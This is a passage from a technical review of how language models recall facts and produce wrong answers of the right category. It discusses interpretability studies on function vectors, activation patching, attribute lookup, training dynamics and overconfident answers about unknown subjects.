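An attribution graph, though, describes a more interpretable stand-in for the model and takes the model's attention patterns as given. It can show that information about Jordan reached the answer, but not why the attention heads copied it. It is therefore less useful for understanding the complication in Pythia-6.9B, where the order in which heads copy information matters.

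### The relation as an instruction

Besides making a list of sports more likely, a relation could act as an instruction that later layers carry out on whatever subject they find. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of this in models that had to infer a task from examples. For example, a prompt might list several countries with their capitals and end with a new country.

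To find the responsible heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on intact prompts and measured

effect(h) = P(correct answer with the replacement) − P(correct answer without it)

In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 448 heads, the researchers kept the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on it. Adding this vector at a single layer, with no examples in the prompt, raised GPT-J's accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, a larger model for which they selected 100 heads, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors also worked in ordinary text. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but continued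 it with Amsterdam when the country-capital vector was added.

When Todd and colleagues converted the country-capital vector directly into token scores, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. Like the output of a relation head, this list contains many answers of the right kind but isn't tied to a particular country. The likely answers are only part of what the vector contains, though. When the researchers replaced the original vectors with new ones that gave the same scores to the top 100 tokens, accuracy fell from 83% to 58% for capitals and from 48% to 5% for antonyms. The original vectors also lost most of their effect when the researchers added them in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to process them.

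A relation therefore seems to have two effects. It directly makes the whole category of answers more likely, and it starts a computation that finds the answer for the particular subject. If the model doesn't know the subject, that computation has nothing to find, but the relation still makes the category more likely.

Some function vectors can be added and subtracted, which gives a rough test of whether the choice of subject and the choice of relation are separate. For lists of countries, GPT-J had one vector for copying the first country, one for copying the last and one for giving the capital of the first. Subtracting the copy-first vector from the sum of the other two should produce the capital of the last country, and it did so 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was given ten worked examples in the prompt instead. The same method mostly failed for translating the last word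 of a list into French, with 6% accuracy compared with 45% from worked examples, so the separation depends on the task.

Later work casts some doubt on the idea that a fixed set of heads carries the task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) chose heads in GPT-J by how far their output on a task departs from their usual output. On one task, only two of the ten heads it chose were also chosen by the original method, yet the resulting vector still worked. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors worked mainly when taken from the colon just before an answer. In the same study, function vectors failed to induce a task without examples in Gemma 3, a newer family of open models.

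### Relation first, entity later

The added-scores account allows the relation and the subject to contribute in any order. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, measured the order in four small open models, using eight families of prompts that included capitals, official languages, plurals, past tenses and chemical symbols. "Entity" here means the item in the question, such as France, not the answer.

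The measure uses activation patching at the last token. In the relation test, the model processes "The capital of France is", but at one layer Agarwal replaces the last token's vector with the one from "The official language of France is". If the output changes from "Paris" to "French", the relation has transferred. In the entity test, the replacement vector comes from "The capital of Japan is", and the entity has transferred if the output changes to "Tokyo". The transfer score at a layer is the share of prompt pairs in which the output switches. Agarwal tested every other layer and defined the onset as the first tested layer where the score was above 0.4 and stayed above 0.4 at the next tested layer.

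| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap, as a share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 44% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 31% |

The relation came before the entity in every model, and also at thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The size of the gap is less certain. In Llama-3.2-3B it was 12 layers at a threshold of 0.4 but only 4 at 0.5, mostly because the relation's onset moved while the entity's hardly did. The relation's influence therefore seems to grow gradually, and the entity's quite suddenly.

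Both prompts in the basic relation test are about France, so the replacement vector might already contain the finished answer "French". To rule this out, Agarwal patched from "The official language of Japan is" into the prompt about the capital of France. An output of "Japanese" would mean that the patch had copied a finished answer, while "French" would mean that it had carried only the relation and later layers had applied it to France. At the best layer in each model, the relation alone transferred in 79% to 86% of cases, and the finished answer in at most 11%. This is strong evidence that, partway through the model, the final position holds the relation the prompt asks about without holding the answer.

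The same setup in later layers produced "Japanese". This result is better read as showing the point at which the model has its answer than as the entity winning over the relation, which is how Agarwal describes it. A late vector probably contains the whole answer, which reflects both Japan and language. Vectors from unrelated prompts also overwrote the output in late layers, in 92% to 97% of cases at the peak.

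Information about the entity is present long before that, at the position of the entity's name. In early layers, replacing the vector at the word "France" with one from "Japan" changed the answer to Tokyo in 90% to 100% of cases, while the same replacement at the last token worked in only about 2%. In late layers the pattern reversed. The delay therefore comes from moving the information to the last token, where the model produces its answer. If a model has learned nothing about a subject, it might have little information to move, and the relation would continue to determine the output at the last token. The model would then give a wrong answer of the right category, but the experiments did not include unknown subjects.

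Steering gave a similar result. In the middle layers, adding a direction for a different relation changed the output to match in 62% to 77% of cases, while adding a direction for a different entity did so in only 1% to 25%. In late layers, entity directions succeeded in 43% to 95% of cases, and relation directions still succeeded in 41% to 76%.

All eight prompt templates put the relation before the entity, so word order might explain part of the gap. Chughtai's study put the subject first in its prompts, and its three most important relation heads (layers 13, 14 and 18) were still somewhat earlier than its top subject heads (layers 17, 17 and 21). Agarwal also cites a 2023 study by Mor Geva and colleagues that found the same order by blocking attention. A harder problem is that changing "capital" to "official language" changes both the relation and the category of the answer, so the experiment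 cannot show whether the model represents "a city" separately from "the capital of". Comparing "the capital of" with "the largest city of" would be a better test, since the answer to both is a city.

A different method shows categories forming first on multiple-choice questions. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used a tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer so that researchers can read off the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in English text, such as "the", and did not yet reflect even the category of answer. By about the middle of the model, the valid options (A, B, C and D, or "positive" and "negative") had risen to the top ranks, and later layers selected among them.

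Gupta and colleagues found support for this account by patching. They took the vector at the answer position from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and put it into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they patched an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. However, the prompts included four solved examples, so the model could have copied the valid options from them, which is easier than working out that an unlisted answer has to be a sport.

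### What happens when the answer is wrong

A model with the same mechanism should still activate the right category of answer when it does not recognise the subject. Lindsey and colleagues found this when they asked Haiku, in its usual role as an assistant, about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. Features related to sports still activated features for naming a sport, but a competing set of features led the model to decline. When the researchers strengthened features that normally signal a known answer, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, and in one case chess.

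This is the most direct evidence that right-category errors occur when the relation contributes to the answer but the subject adds nothing useful. But the researchers induced the error, and the graph traced the first word of the apology, not the choice of "Pickleball". It shows that the conditions for the error were present, but does not show how the model picked one sport over another.

The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes a small test on an open model that fits the same account. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model's top prediction was golf, at 12.1%. Basketball had a probability of 3.4%, compared with 72.8% when the prompt named Michael Jordan. The experimenter then added the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin to the Batkin prompt. At twice their normal strength, these features raised basketball to 12.5%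 and made it the top answer, as expected if the model adds the subject's contribution to the category's. At five times their normal strength, the top answer was "course", which isn't a sport, so a large enough change to the subject's features also damaged the category.

Removing those features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points. But removing the same number of random features lowered it by about 29, so the removal test provides no evidence specific to Jordan. The post reported no such control for the strengthening test, which covered only one made-up athlete.

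Gupta and colleagues offer a brief comparison for natural errors. When models recalled facts correctly, a one-token answer first reached the top rank at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B. In Agarwal's test, the entity also began to control Llama-3-8B's answer at around layer 20. The first token of a longer answer reached the top rank at about layer 25 in both models, and the tokens after it appeared at much earlier layers.

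To study incorrect recall, Gupta and colleagues separated wrong facts from other continuations. "The capital of USA is" might lead to "New York" or to "the best city in the world", and only the first is a factual error. They used Gemini 2.5 to identify the wrong facts and mark where each one ended. Later tokens again tended to appear in earlier layers than the first, but the first token of a longer wrong answer no longer took more layers than a one-token answer. The researchers suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort. Wrong answers might also be more common names, which would be easier to predict. The researchers did not check whether the wrong answers were of the right kind, or whether other answers in the category rose first, so the comparison does not show whether the category forms before the entity in errors.

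Splitting the scores of natural errors by source token would be more informative, because a right-category error can arise in at least two ways. In the invented example, a model with no information about the subject would have basketball and tennis tied at 15, and a slight default toward one would decide the answer. A model with a false association might have subject heads that add 5 to tennis, giving it 20 against basketball's 15. Both models could answer "tennis" with the same contribution from the relation, but they would differ in what they retrieved about the subject.

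## How a model retrieves the particular entity

A relation such as "plays the sport of" raises the scores of many sports at once, so the model has to get the particular sport from what it has stored about the subject. This takes several steps, and a fault at each step should produce a different kind of error. Researchers have learned most of what they know about these steps from facts that models recalled correctly. They have induced some of the faults by interfering with a model, but have observed few of them in the errors that models make without interference.

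### Following one fact through the network

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) divides recall into three steps. When a model processes the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", its early layers first add facts about the company to the vector at the last token of the company's name. Information about the relation then reaches the final token, "by". Finally, attention heads at "by" use that information to extract "Apple" from the vector at the name.

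An earlier study had pointed to the last token of the name. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing, the form of activation patching that adds noise to "Space Needle" and then restores one internal state at a time. They compared the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, the corrupted run (with the noise) and each restored run:

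total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the name's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring an MLP output recovered at most 6.6 points, while restoring an attention output recovered at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name.

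The corrupted run artificially creates one fault, a weak subject representation. The relation is intact but the model has little information about the subject, so it should name some other city. This is an inference, because the study measured only the probability of the right answer, not which answer replaced it.

Geva and colleagues tested when information moves between tokens, using about 1,200 correctly recalled facts for each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Because only attention can move information between positions, they stopped the final token from attending to chosen tokens over a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J). Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which include the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The relation reached the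 final token first even when the researchers varied the order of subject and relation in the prompt, so word order is unlikely to explain Agarwal's similar result.

To see what the subject's vector contained, they converted it into scores for every token in the vocabulary and checked the top 50 against Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Excluding common words, the share of these tokens that appeared in the paragraphs rose through the layers to almost 50%. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Cancelling the outputs of early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

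Some of the top tokens would be wrong answers of the right kind. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A blurred subject vector might therefore favour particular wrong countries rather than all countries equally. This is also an inference, since the study excluded wrong answers.

### Turning a name into facts

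Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" identifies the basketball player, so the model has to combine them before it can recall anything. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts by a Google DeepMind team, studied how Pythia-2.8B does this for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They found three stages:

1. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy the first name to the position of the last name, where the model roughly adds the two together.
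2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the sum into a vector from which a simple linear formula can read the sport.
3. Attention heads, chiefly one in layer 16, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

The Google DeepMind team checked this account by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones. A linear formula built from the weights of the layer-16 head classified 98% of the athletes correctly. Accuracy was still 85% when they also removed attention from layer 2 onwards and stopped after layer 6. The formula worked fairly well even when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, so the model looks up the sport whether or not the prompt includes a question about it.

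Adding the names together creates a problem. A linear score for "plays basketball" gives each part of a name a fixed number of points, so for any such score

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the names of the two real players each score 12 and the model treats any name scoring above 10 as a basketball player's. Swapping their last names leaves the total at 24, so at least one of the swapped names scores 12 or more and is also treated as a player's. To avoid this, the model needs to respond only when both parts of the name are present. A neuron can do this by computing max(0, a + b − 1), where a is 1 if the first name is Michael, b is 1 if the last name is Jordan, and each is 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for "Michael Smith".

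The Google DeepMind team first considered whether many shared neurons each perform this check and directly output everything the model knows about the person. Several experiments contradicted that idea, but a looser hypothesis, which the team calls hash and lookup, held up better. Under this hypothesis, early layers scramble the sum so that names that share a part no longer resemble each other, and later layers attach facts to the scrambled result.

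They measured the scrambling with swapped names like those above, on a scale where 0 means the sum rule still holds and 1 means the swapped names are no closer to the real ones than arbitrary unknown names. Outputs of the MLP layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 when the weights were random. The residual stream, which accumulates these outputs, rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6. Much of the additive structure therefore survives at the point where the sport is readable. The model could give an unknown athlete the sport of a famous one with the same surname, which would be a right-category error with a traceable cause. The posts do not report which sports the model gave to the swapped names, so this error is inferred.

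The lookup also seems to handle each fact separately. The researchers switched off neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. Different facts depended mostly on different neurons, so a model could plausibly fail to retrieve his sport but still retrieve his team. One neuron in layer 5 responded more to baseball players than to other players, with an AUROC of 0.89. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players by the equivalent of the right answer's probability falling from about 85% to 75%.

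According to a footnote in the same post, MLP layer 1 seemed to help later heads detect whether a name belonged to an athlete, and so whether to extract a sport at all, but it did not seem to affect which sport. If detecting an athlete is separate from looking up the athlete's sport, the first step could work while the second failed, and the model would extract the wrong sport. The researchers studied only one small model, though, and think they mostly failed to explain how the lookup works.

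Their sample may also include some lucky guesses. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, partly because a model guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time. This threshold reduces the number of lucky guesses but may not remove them all, and any study restricted to correct answers may include a few.

### Whether a fact has one location

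Meng and colleagues conjectured that a model could store any fact in a single MLP layer in the middle of the network. To test this, they rewrote the weights of one such layer so that GPT-2 XL would place the Space Needle in Paris. On a test set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary retraining of a single layer produced the new answer 99.6% of the time. Geva and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Peter Hase and others changed facts by editing weights outside the places where tracing had located those facts. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

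Attention heads also hold some facts. When attention extracted the answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject to that answer in 30% of cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-style models, but that Qwen-based models keep more of their factual associations in attention.

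In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers a model needs to recall a fact. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first took the vectors at Merkel's name from one layer and reused them in all later layers. The earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" marked the end of the lookup. They then skipped layers before that point, filling each skipped layer with the states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer changed to "English", the skipped layers were necessary.

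They repeated the search without the early end point to see whether deeper layers could have the same effect. The table covers 2,000 correctly recalled facts per model.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the lookup ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average number of steps needed, counting the initial embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Facts for which the model could skip a layer | 33% | 79% |
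| Facts with an alternative set of layers | 80% | 83% |
| Average number of steps in the alternative | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer at which the alternative ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

These results are hard to reconcile with a single storage site. Replacing the finished subject vector and the later ones with another subject's states broke the answer in more than 94% of cases, so the finished vector is necessary. But it is often not enough by itself. When the researchers gave Llama only that vector and replaced all the earlier ones, the model failed on about 44% of facts. A retrieval fault might therefore lie in an intermediate state, even if the final vector looks normal.

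Redundancy should also protect against faults, because a model that loses one route to a fact could use another. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether models use the alternative routes in ordinary runs or only when an experimenter forces them to. The answer "English" for Merkel is a right-category error, but the experiment caused it by replacing her internal states with Gates's.

### Picking the right attribute

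A good subject vector contains many facts, so the model must select one. In GPT-2, the right answer ranked on average about 1,000th among the tokens that the subject's vector favoured, and attention moved it to first place. Geva and colleagues found that an attention layer put the final answer first for 68% of queries, compared with 31% for MLP layers. When they stopped the final token from attending to the subject, attention layers did so for only 30%.

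If selection failed, the model should give a different fact about the same subject. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, observed this in small models that they trained on random facts. Each of 4,096 subjects had one answer per relation, and all relations drew on the same pool of 4,096 possible answers. The researchers proved that a one-layer transformer can store all the facts in the subjects' embeddings, the vectors with which the model begins. An embedding of

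d = 6R log(N) + 1

dimensions is enough for N subjects and R relations. Each subject's embedding contains codes for all of its answers, and the MLP only has to pick the code for the requested relation.

Training produced something similar. With 16 relations, a model learned every fact with 128 dimensions, but needed 512 when the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values. They also froze a trained MLP and wrote new facts into the embeddings. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without retraining, so its MLP had learned to select answers rather than store them.

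The informative errors came from models with 24 to 48 dimensions, which were too small to hold all the facts. In 78% to 84% of their errors, these models gave an answer that was true of the right subject but belonged to a different relation, compared with 0.37% by chance. When they were wrong, the right answer typically ranked third out of 4,096. The researchers did not induce these errors by altering a trained model, so the fault counts as observed, though only in toy models.

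This fault is a poor match for the pickleball answer, however. In the experiment, all relations shared one pool of answers by design, so every wrong answer was the right kind of thing. In a real model, the same fault would often produce "Lakers" when the question asks for a sport. The wrong answer would be the right kind of thing only where two relations take the same kind of answer, as with the confusion of birth and death dates in *FactNet*. Ravfogel and colleagues compare their errors to a model confusing one capital city with another, but that example better fits a less common type of error they call crowding, in which the model gives the answer for a subject with a similar vector, or an answer whose code resembles the right one.

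They left the link to errors in pretrained models for future work, but did look for the same kind of storage in those models. On human-curated facts that three pretrained models knew, a linear probe on the subject's vector found the right answer 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. As with any probe, this does not show that the models use the information.

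### Answers that change with time

The right answer to some questions depends on the year. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid. If the year is changed to 2020, the answer is Juventus. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on facts that a model recalled correctly for at least two years with different answers.

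Blocking attention showed that the year affects recall in two ways. Attention carries it to the subject's tokens in the early and middle layers, and directly to the final token from the middle layers onwards. Another experiment tested the route through the subject by moving the vector at the end of the name from one year's prompt to the other's. This raised the score of the first year's answer, lowered that of the second year's, and barely changed the scores of answers from other years. A general difference between the two years, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The year therefore changes what the model represents about Ronaldo in particular.

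On the direct route, MLP layers near the output turn the year into a preference for one answer. Transferring only the information passed directly from the year to the final token moved the scores 37% to 49% of the way towards the other year's answer. With the MLP outputs held fixed, the same transfer moved them by 1% or less. The effects of the two routes were roughly additive. The subject route contributed 64% to 75% of the combined effect for relations involving political and other positions, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams.

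If the year did not affect the model's answer, the model should name a team from another time. "Real Madrid" for 2020 would be an outdated object, the right kind of thing and once true of Ronaldo. Niwa and colleagues induced shifts towards such answers but studied only questions that the models got right, so it is an inference that this fault also occurs naturally. It might be more common when the year follows the name, because a model's vector for "Ronaldo" cannot contain information from later words. The researchers did not test that order because it would make the English prompts unusual in other ways.

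### The same subject under another name

Natural errors appear when researchers change only the subject's name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 14,672 facts, using alternative names from Wikipedia redirects, which send readers from one title to another. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also correctly identified Stan Coveleski as a baseball player, but called "Stan Covaleski" an actor.

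In a pilot with the same model, 23.7% of the name pairs produced inconsistent results. In the main study, small changes in spelling, punctuation or accents caused the fewest switches between right and wrong answers. Alternative names and abbreviations caused the most, and initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. A model that answers wrongly may therefore still have learned the fact but be unable to retrieve it reliably from that particular name, as the lookup account would predict for a string of tokens that was rare in training.

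Different names for the same subject do share some stored facts, though. Pythia-12B was more accurate when its training text mentioned the subject more often under any name, even after the researchers controlled for the frequency of the name in the question. The partial correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.07 for the name itself. Both correlations are weak. The study also did not examine the models' internal states, so it cannot show that the fault lies in the early layers.

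A right answer under one name can also be a lucky guess. Pythia-12B wrongly said that José García Castro played baseball, then correctly answered soccer for "Pepillo II", another of his names. Soccer would be a good guess for many unknown athletes. Nishida and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so they didn't count how many errors stayed in the right category. All three wrong answers in their published examples stayed in the right category, but two of them were "actor", which looks more like a default occupation than a fact about someone else.

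## Where the substitute entity comes from

The simplest explanation for a default answer such as "actor" is that a model without the right fact falls back on its answer prior, the answers it would give about anyone. This fits early training well. But once a model has learned facts about some people, it also gives confident answers about people it has never seen, and the answer prior alone would not produce those answers.

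### Learning the distribution before the people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on biographies of invented people. Their main model had 44 million parameters and learned about 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. A program picked the values at random from fixed lists (200 universities, for example), so a person's name did not help predict their attributes. The name and the type of attribute always came before the value, and the test sentences used wordings the model had not seen for that person, so the model had to recall the value to predict it.

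The researchers compared the model's loss with a no-knowledge baseline, which is the loss of a predictor that knows how common each value is but knows nothing about any individual. For 200 equally common universities, the baseline is log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits. Training went through three phases:

1. The loss quickly fell to the baseline, as the model learned the overall distribution of values.
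2. It stayed there for a long time.
3. It fell below the baseline as the model learned facts about individuals.

A model that has no information about specific individuals can match the baseline only by giving nearly all its probability to universities when the sentence calls for a university. During the plateau, almost all its wrong answers would therefore have been in the right category and drawn directly from the answer prior. The same phases appeared in models with up to 400 million parameters.

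The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. A model can learn that a university goes with a particular person only if that person appears in training more than once. The main model trained on 128 biographies per step, so each of the 64,000 people appeared about once every 500 steps. With 128,000 people, each would appear about once every 1,000 steps.

Although the loss hardly moves during the plateau, the model is changing internally. Zucchet and colleagues showed this with an experiment they call attention patching, which, unlike activation patching, intervenes throughout training. They trained a reference model and saved copies at several points. Then they trained a new model from the same initial weights, making it use the attention patterns that one of the saved copies produced on the same text, while it still had to learn everything else.

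A new model given attention patterns from after the plateau had no plateau, and patterns from late in the plateau helped more than patterns from early in it. During the plateau, therefore, a model learns at least in part where to direct its attention. As the plateau went on, the original model attended more and more to the person's name when it was about to predict a value.

Attention patterns from early in training, after 500 or 1,000 steps, were worse than those of an untrained model. At that point the model mostly attended to the words that indicate the type of attribute, which is enough to learn the answer prior but not to learn about anyone in particular. Training traces errors back along the paths that information took, so if little information comes from the name, little correction reaches the layers that process the name.

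Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a much simpler model goes through a similar stage. Their model has a single attention head with a simplified form of attention, and each prompt contains a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens. No two relations share an answer. Partway through training, the model's output matches the distribution of answers for the relation, regardless of the subject. They call this the "hallucination" stage, and any wrong answer drawn from this distribution is a right-category error.

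Real training data mention some people far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the i-th person appear with probability proportional to i^−α. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the most common person appears about five times as often as the tenth. The model can learn where to look from the people it sees often, and this skill carries over to the rest, but it still learns the rare people slowly. A model trained on ordinary text presumably has a working recall mechanism but has learned little about many people.

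### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on 16,000 people who did not appear in the training data. The model's loss on these people rose above the no-knowledge baseline shortly after the plateau, just as it began to learn about individuals. If the model had fallen back on the answer prior for them, its loss would have stayed at the baseline.

A small example shows what a loss above the baseline means. Suppose there are four equally common universities. A guesser that gives each a probability of 0.25 loses 2 bits every time. An overconfident guesser picks one at random, gives it 0.91, and gives each of the others 0.03. It loses 0.14 bits when its pick is right and 5.06 bits when it is wrong, which happens three times in four, so its average loss is about 3.8 bits.

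Both guessers are right a quarter of the time if they name their top choice, and all their errors are universities, so counting right-category errors would not distinguish them. Their difference in confidence still matters for the sceptical view, because a well-calibrated predictor would behave like the honest guesser. The trained model behaved more like the overconfident one, although it was less confident about strangers than about people it had learned about.

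The values were about equally common in training, so frequency does little to explain why the model favored one of them. The preference probably came from the stranger's name, but it could also have been a default shared by all unfamiliar names. Either would raise the average loss. Zucchet and colleagues left open which known people influence the answers about a stranger.

The storage scheme that Nichani and colleagues analysed suggests how a name could have this effect. In their scheme, a network stores many pairs of inputs and answers on top of one another in the same weights. For a name x, its output is approximately

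output(x) = sum over stored names x′ of (e_x · e_x′)^k × u(x′)

where

- e_x and e_x′ are the vectors for the two names, and their product is 1 if the names are identical;
- u(x′) is the vector for the answer that belongs to the stored name x′;
- k is 1 for a single matrix and can be larger for an MLP.

When a name is stored, its own term has a weight of 1 and normally dominates the sum. A new name has no term of its own, but the sum still produces an output. Suppose a stranger's name has a similarity of 0.6 to the name of a Yale graduate and 0.3 to that of an Oxford graduate. With k at 1, Yale gets twice the weight of Oxford. With k at 3, the weights are 0.216 and 0.027, so Yale gets eight times as much. The network would favour Yale, though less strongly than it would favour the stranger's own university if it had stored that.

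This would explain why the answers about strangers were specific but less confident. It also fits the Google DeepMind team's finding that part of the similarity between names survives in the layers where Pythia-2.8B looks up an athlete's sport. But this explanation is an inference, since Nichani and colleagues did not study the answers their networks give for new names. Zucchet and colleagues expect that storing more people in the same number of neurons would bring the names closer together and make strangers harder to tell apart from known people.

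Limited memory may also make some overconfidence unavoidable. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats the model as having to separate a small number of random facts from a huge number of plausible statements. With too little memory to do this perfectly, the model will tend to accept many false statements as facts. Bloom filters, which store large sets compactly, make the same kind of error. They never reject an item in the set, but sometimes accept one that is not. The theorem offers a reason why false answers get high scores, but it doesn't predict which false answer a model will choose.

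### Relations that one formula can fit

Some relations produce more unsupported answers than others. Lu and colleagues propose that this depends on whether a model can get from the subject to the object with a single formula. They fitted the formula

ô = W s + b

where s is the subject's vector in a middle layer and ô is the predicted vector for the object in a late layer. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject of the relation. A map of this form is called affine. They fitted it to three quarters of the known pairs for a relation and used the rest to calculate

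Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

where o is the object's actual vector and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The score measures how much closer the formula gets to the object than the subject's own vector was. It was 0.94 for the country of a landmark but only 0.62 for the chief executive of a company.

A formula like this gives an output for any subject, including one the model knows nothing about. The fitting method ensures that the formula maps the average subject to the average object, so its output for an unfamiliar landmark with nothing distinctive about it should fall somewhere among the countries. If no single formula fits a relation, the model would need to have stored the particular fact. Lu and colleagues suggest that a gap in its knowledge is then easier to detect.

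To test this, they built SyntHal, a set of questions about 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations. When asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in, one model answered the United States. They gave the questions to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often each model named something instead of declining to answer. The average ranged from 21% for Llama-3.1-8B to 87% for Qwen2.5-7B. Each model named something more often for relations with a higher Δcos, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The correlation was 0.90 in a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion.

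They also collected 13,960 wrong answers about real subjects. About 81% were plausible fillers of the requested role, not counting invented names. The share of plausible fillers was again higher for relations with a higher Δcos, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.82. The models' accuracy on the questions they answered was also higher for these relations. The same structure may therefore help a model answer correctly when it has learned the fact and name something of the right kind, such as another country, when it hasn't.

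The evidence is correlational, though, and each correlation for the invented subjects is based on 15 relations. Lu and colleagues did not check whether the formula predicts individual wrong answers. If the formula is responsible for those answers, applying it to the vector for "Tedoso Hall" should give something close to the vector for "United States". The same should hold for other invented landmarks and the countries the model names for them.

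A more serious difficulty is that some relations have far fewer likely answers than others. There are only a few continents, for example, while almost every family has a different father. Having few likely answers concentrates the answer prior and makes a plausible guess easy, but it may also make the formula score well. If the vectors for all countries point in similar directions, even a formula that ignored the landmark and always predicted the average country vector could have a high Δcos.

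The fitted formulas used the subject to some extent. In a related test, they led to the same first token as the full model in 53% to 56% of cases, compared with about 20% for always choosing the most common token. Δcos was closely correlated with success in this test, but that does not show that the formula, rather than the shortage of likely answers, explains why some relations produce more unsupported answers.

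Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two by controlling for the spread of correct answers. One of their measures is the effective number of answers,

N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is the share of each correct answer. Four equally common answers give an N of 4. If one answer has a share of 0.91 and three have 0.03 each, N is only about 1.5. When they controlled for the logarithm of N, Δcos no longer significantly predicted how often the models answered questions about invented subjects (p = 0.09). It narrowly missed significance for the plausibility of wrong answers about real subjects (p = 0.053). It remained significant with five other sets of controls, but N is the control that most directly measures how concentrated the answers are.

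N and model identity together explained about 61% of the variation in the rate of unsupported answers, and adding Δcos raised this to about 65%. So Δcos may contribute something, but an ordinary answer prior could account for most of the pattern. Experiments that change the formula's output inside a model would be more convincing than further correlations.

The instructions also strongly affected how often models answered. In the main test, models were told to answer with a single short phrase. Without that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 0.1% of the questions about invented subjects. When told to answer only if they knew, all four models answered 4% or fewer. Linearity may affect which questions have a plausible answer available, but it does not make the model give one.

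### Frequent answers that displace rare ones

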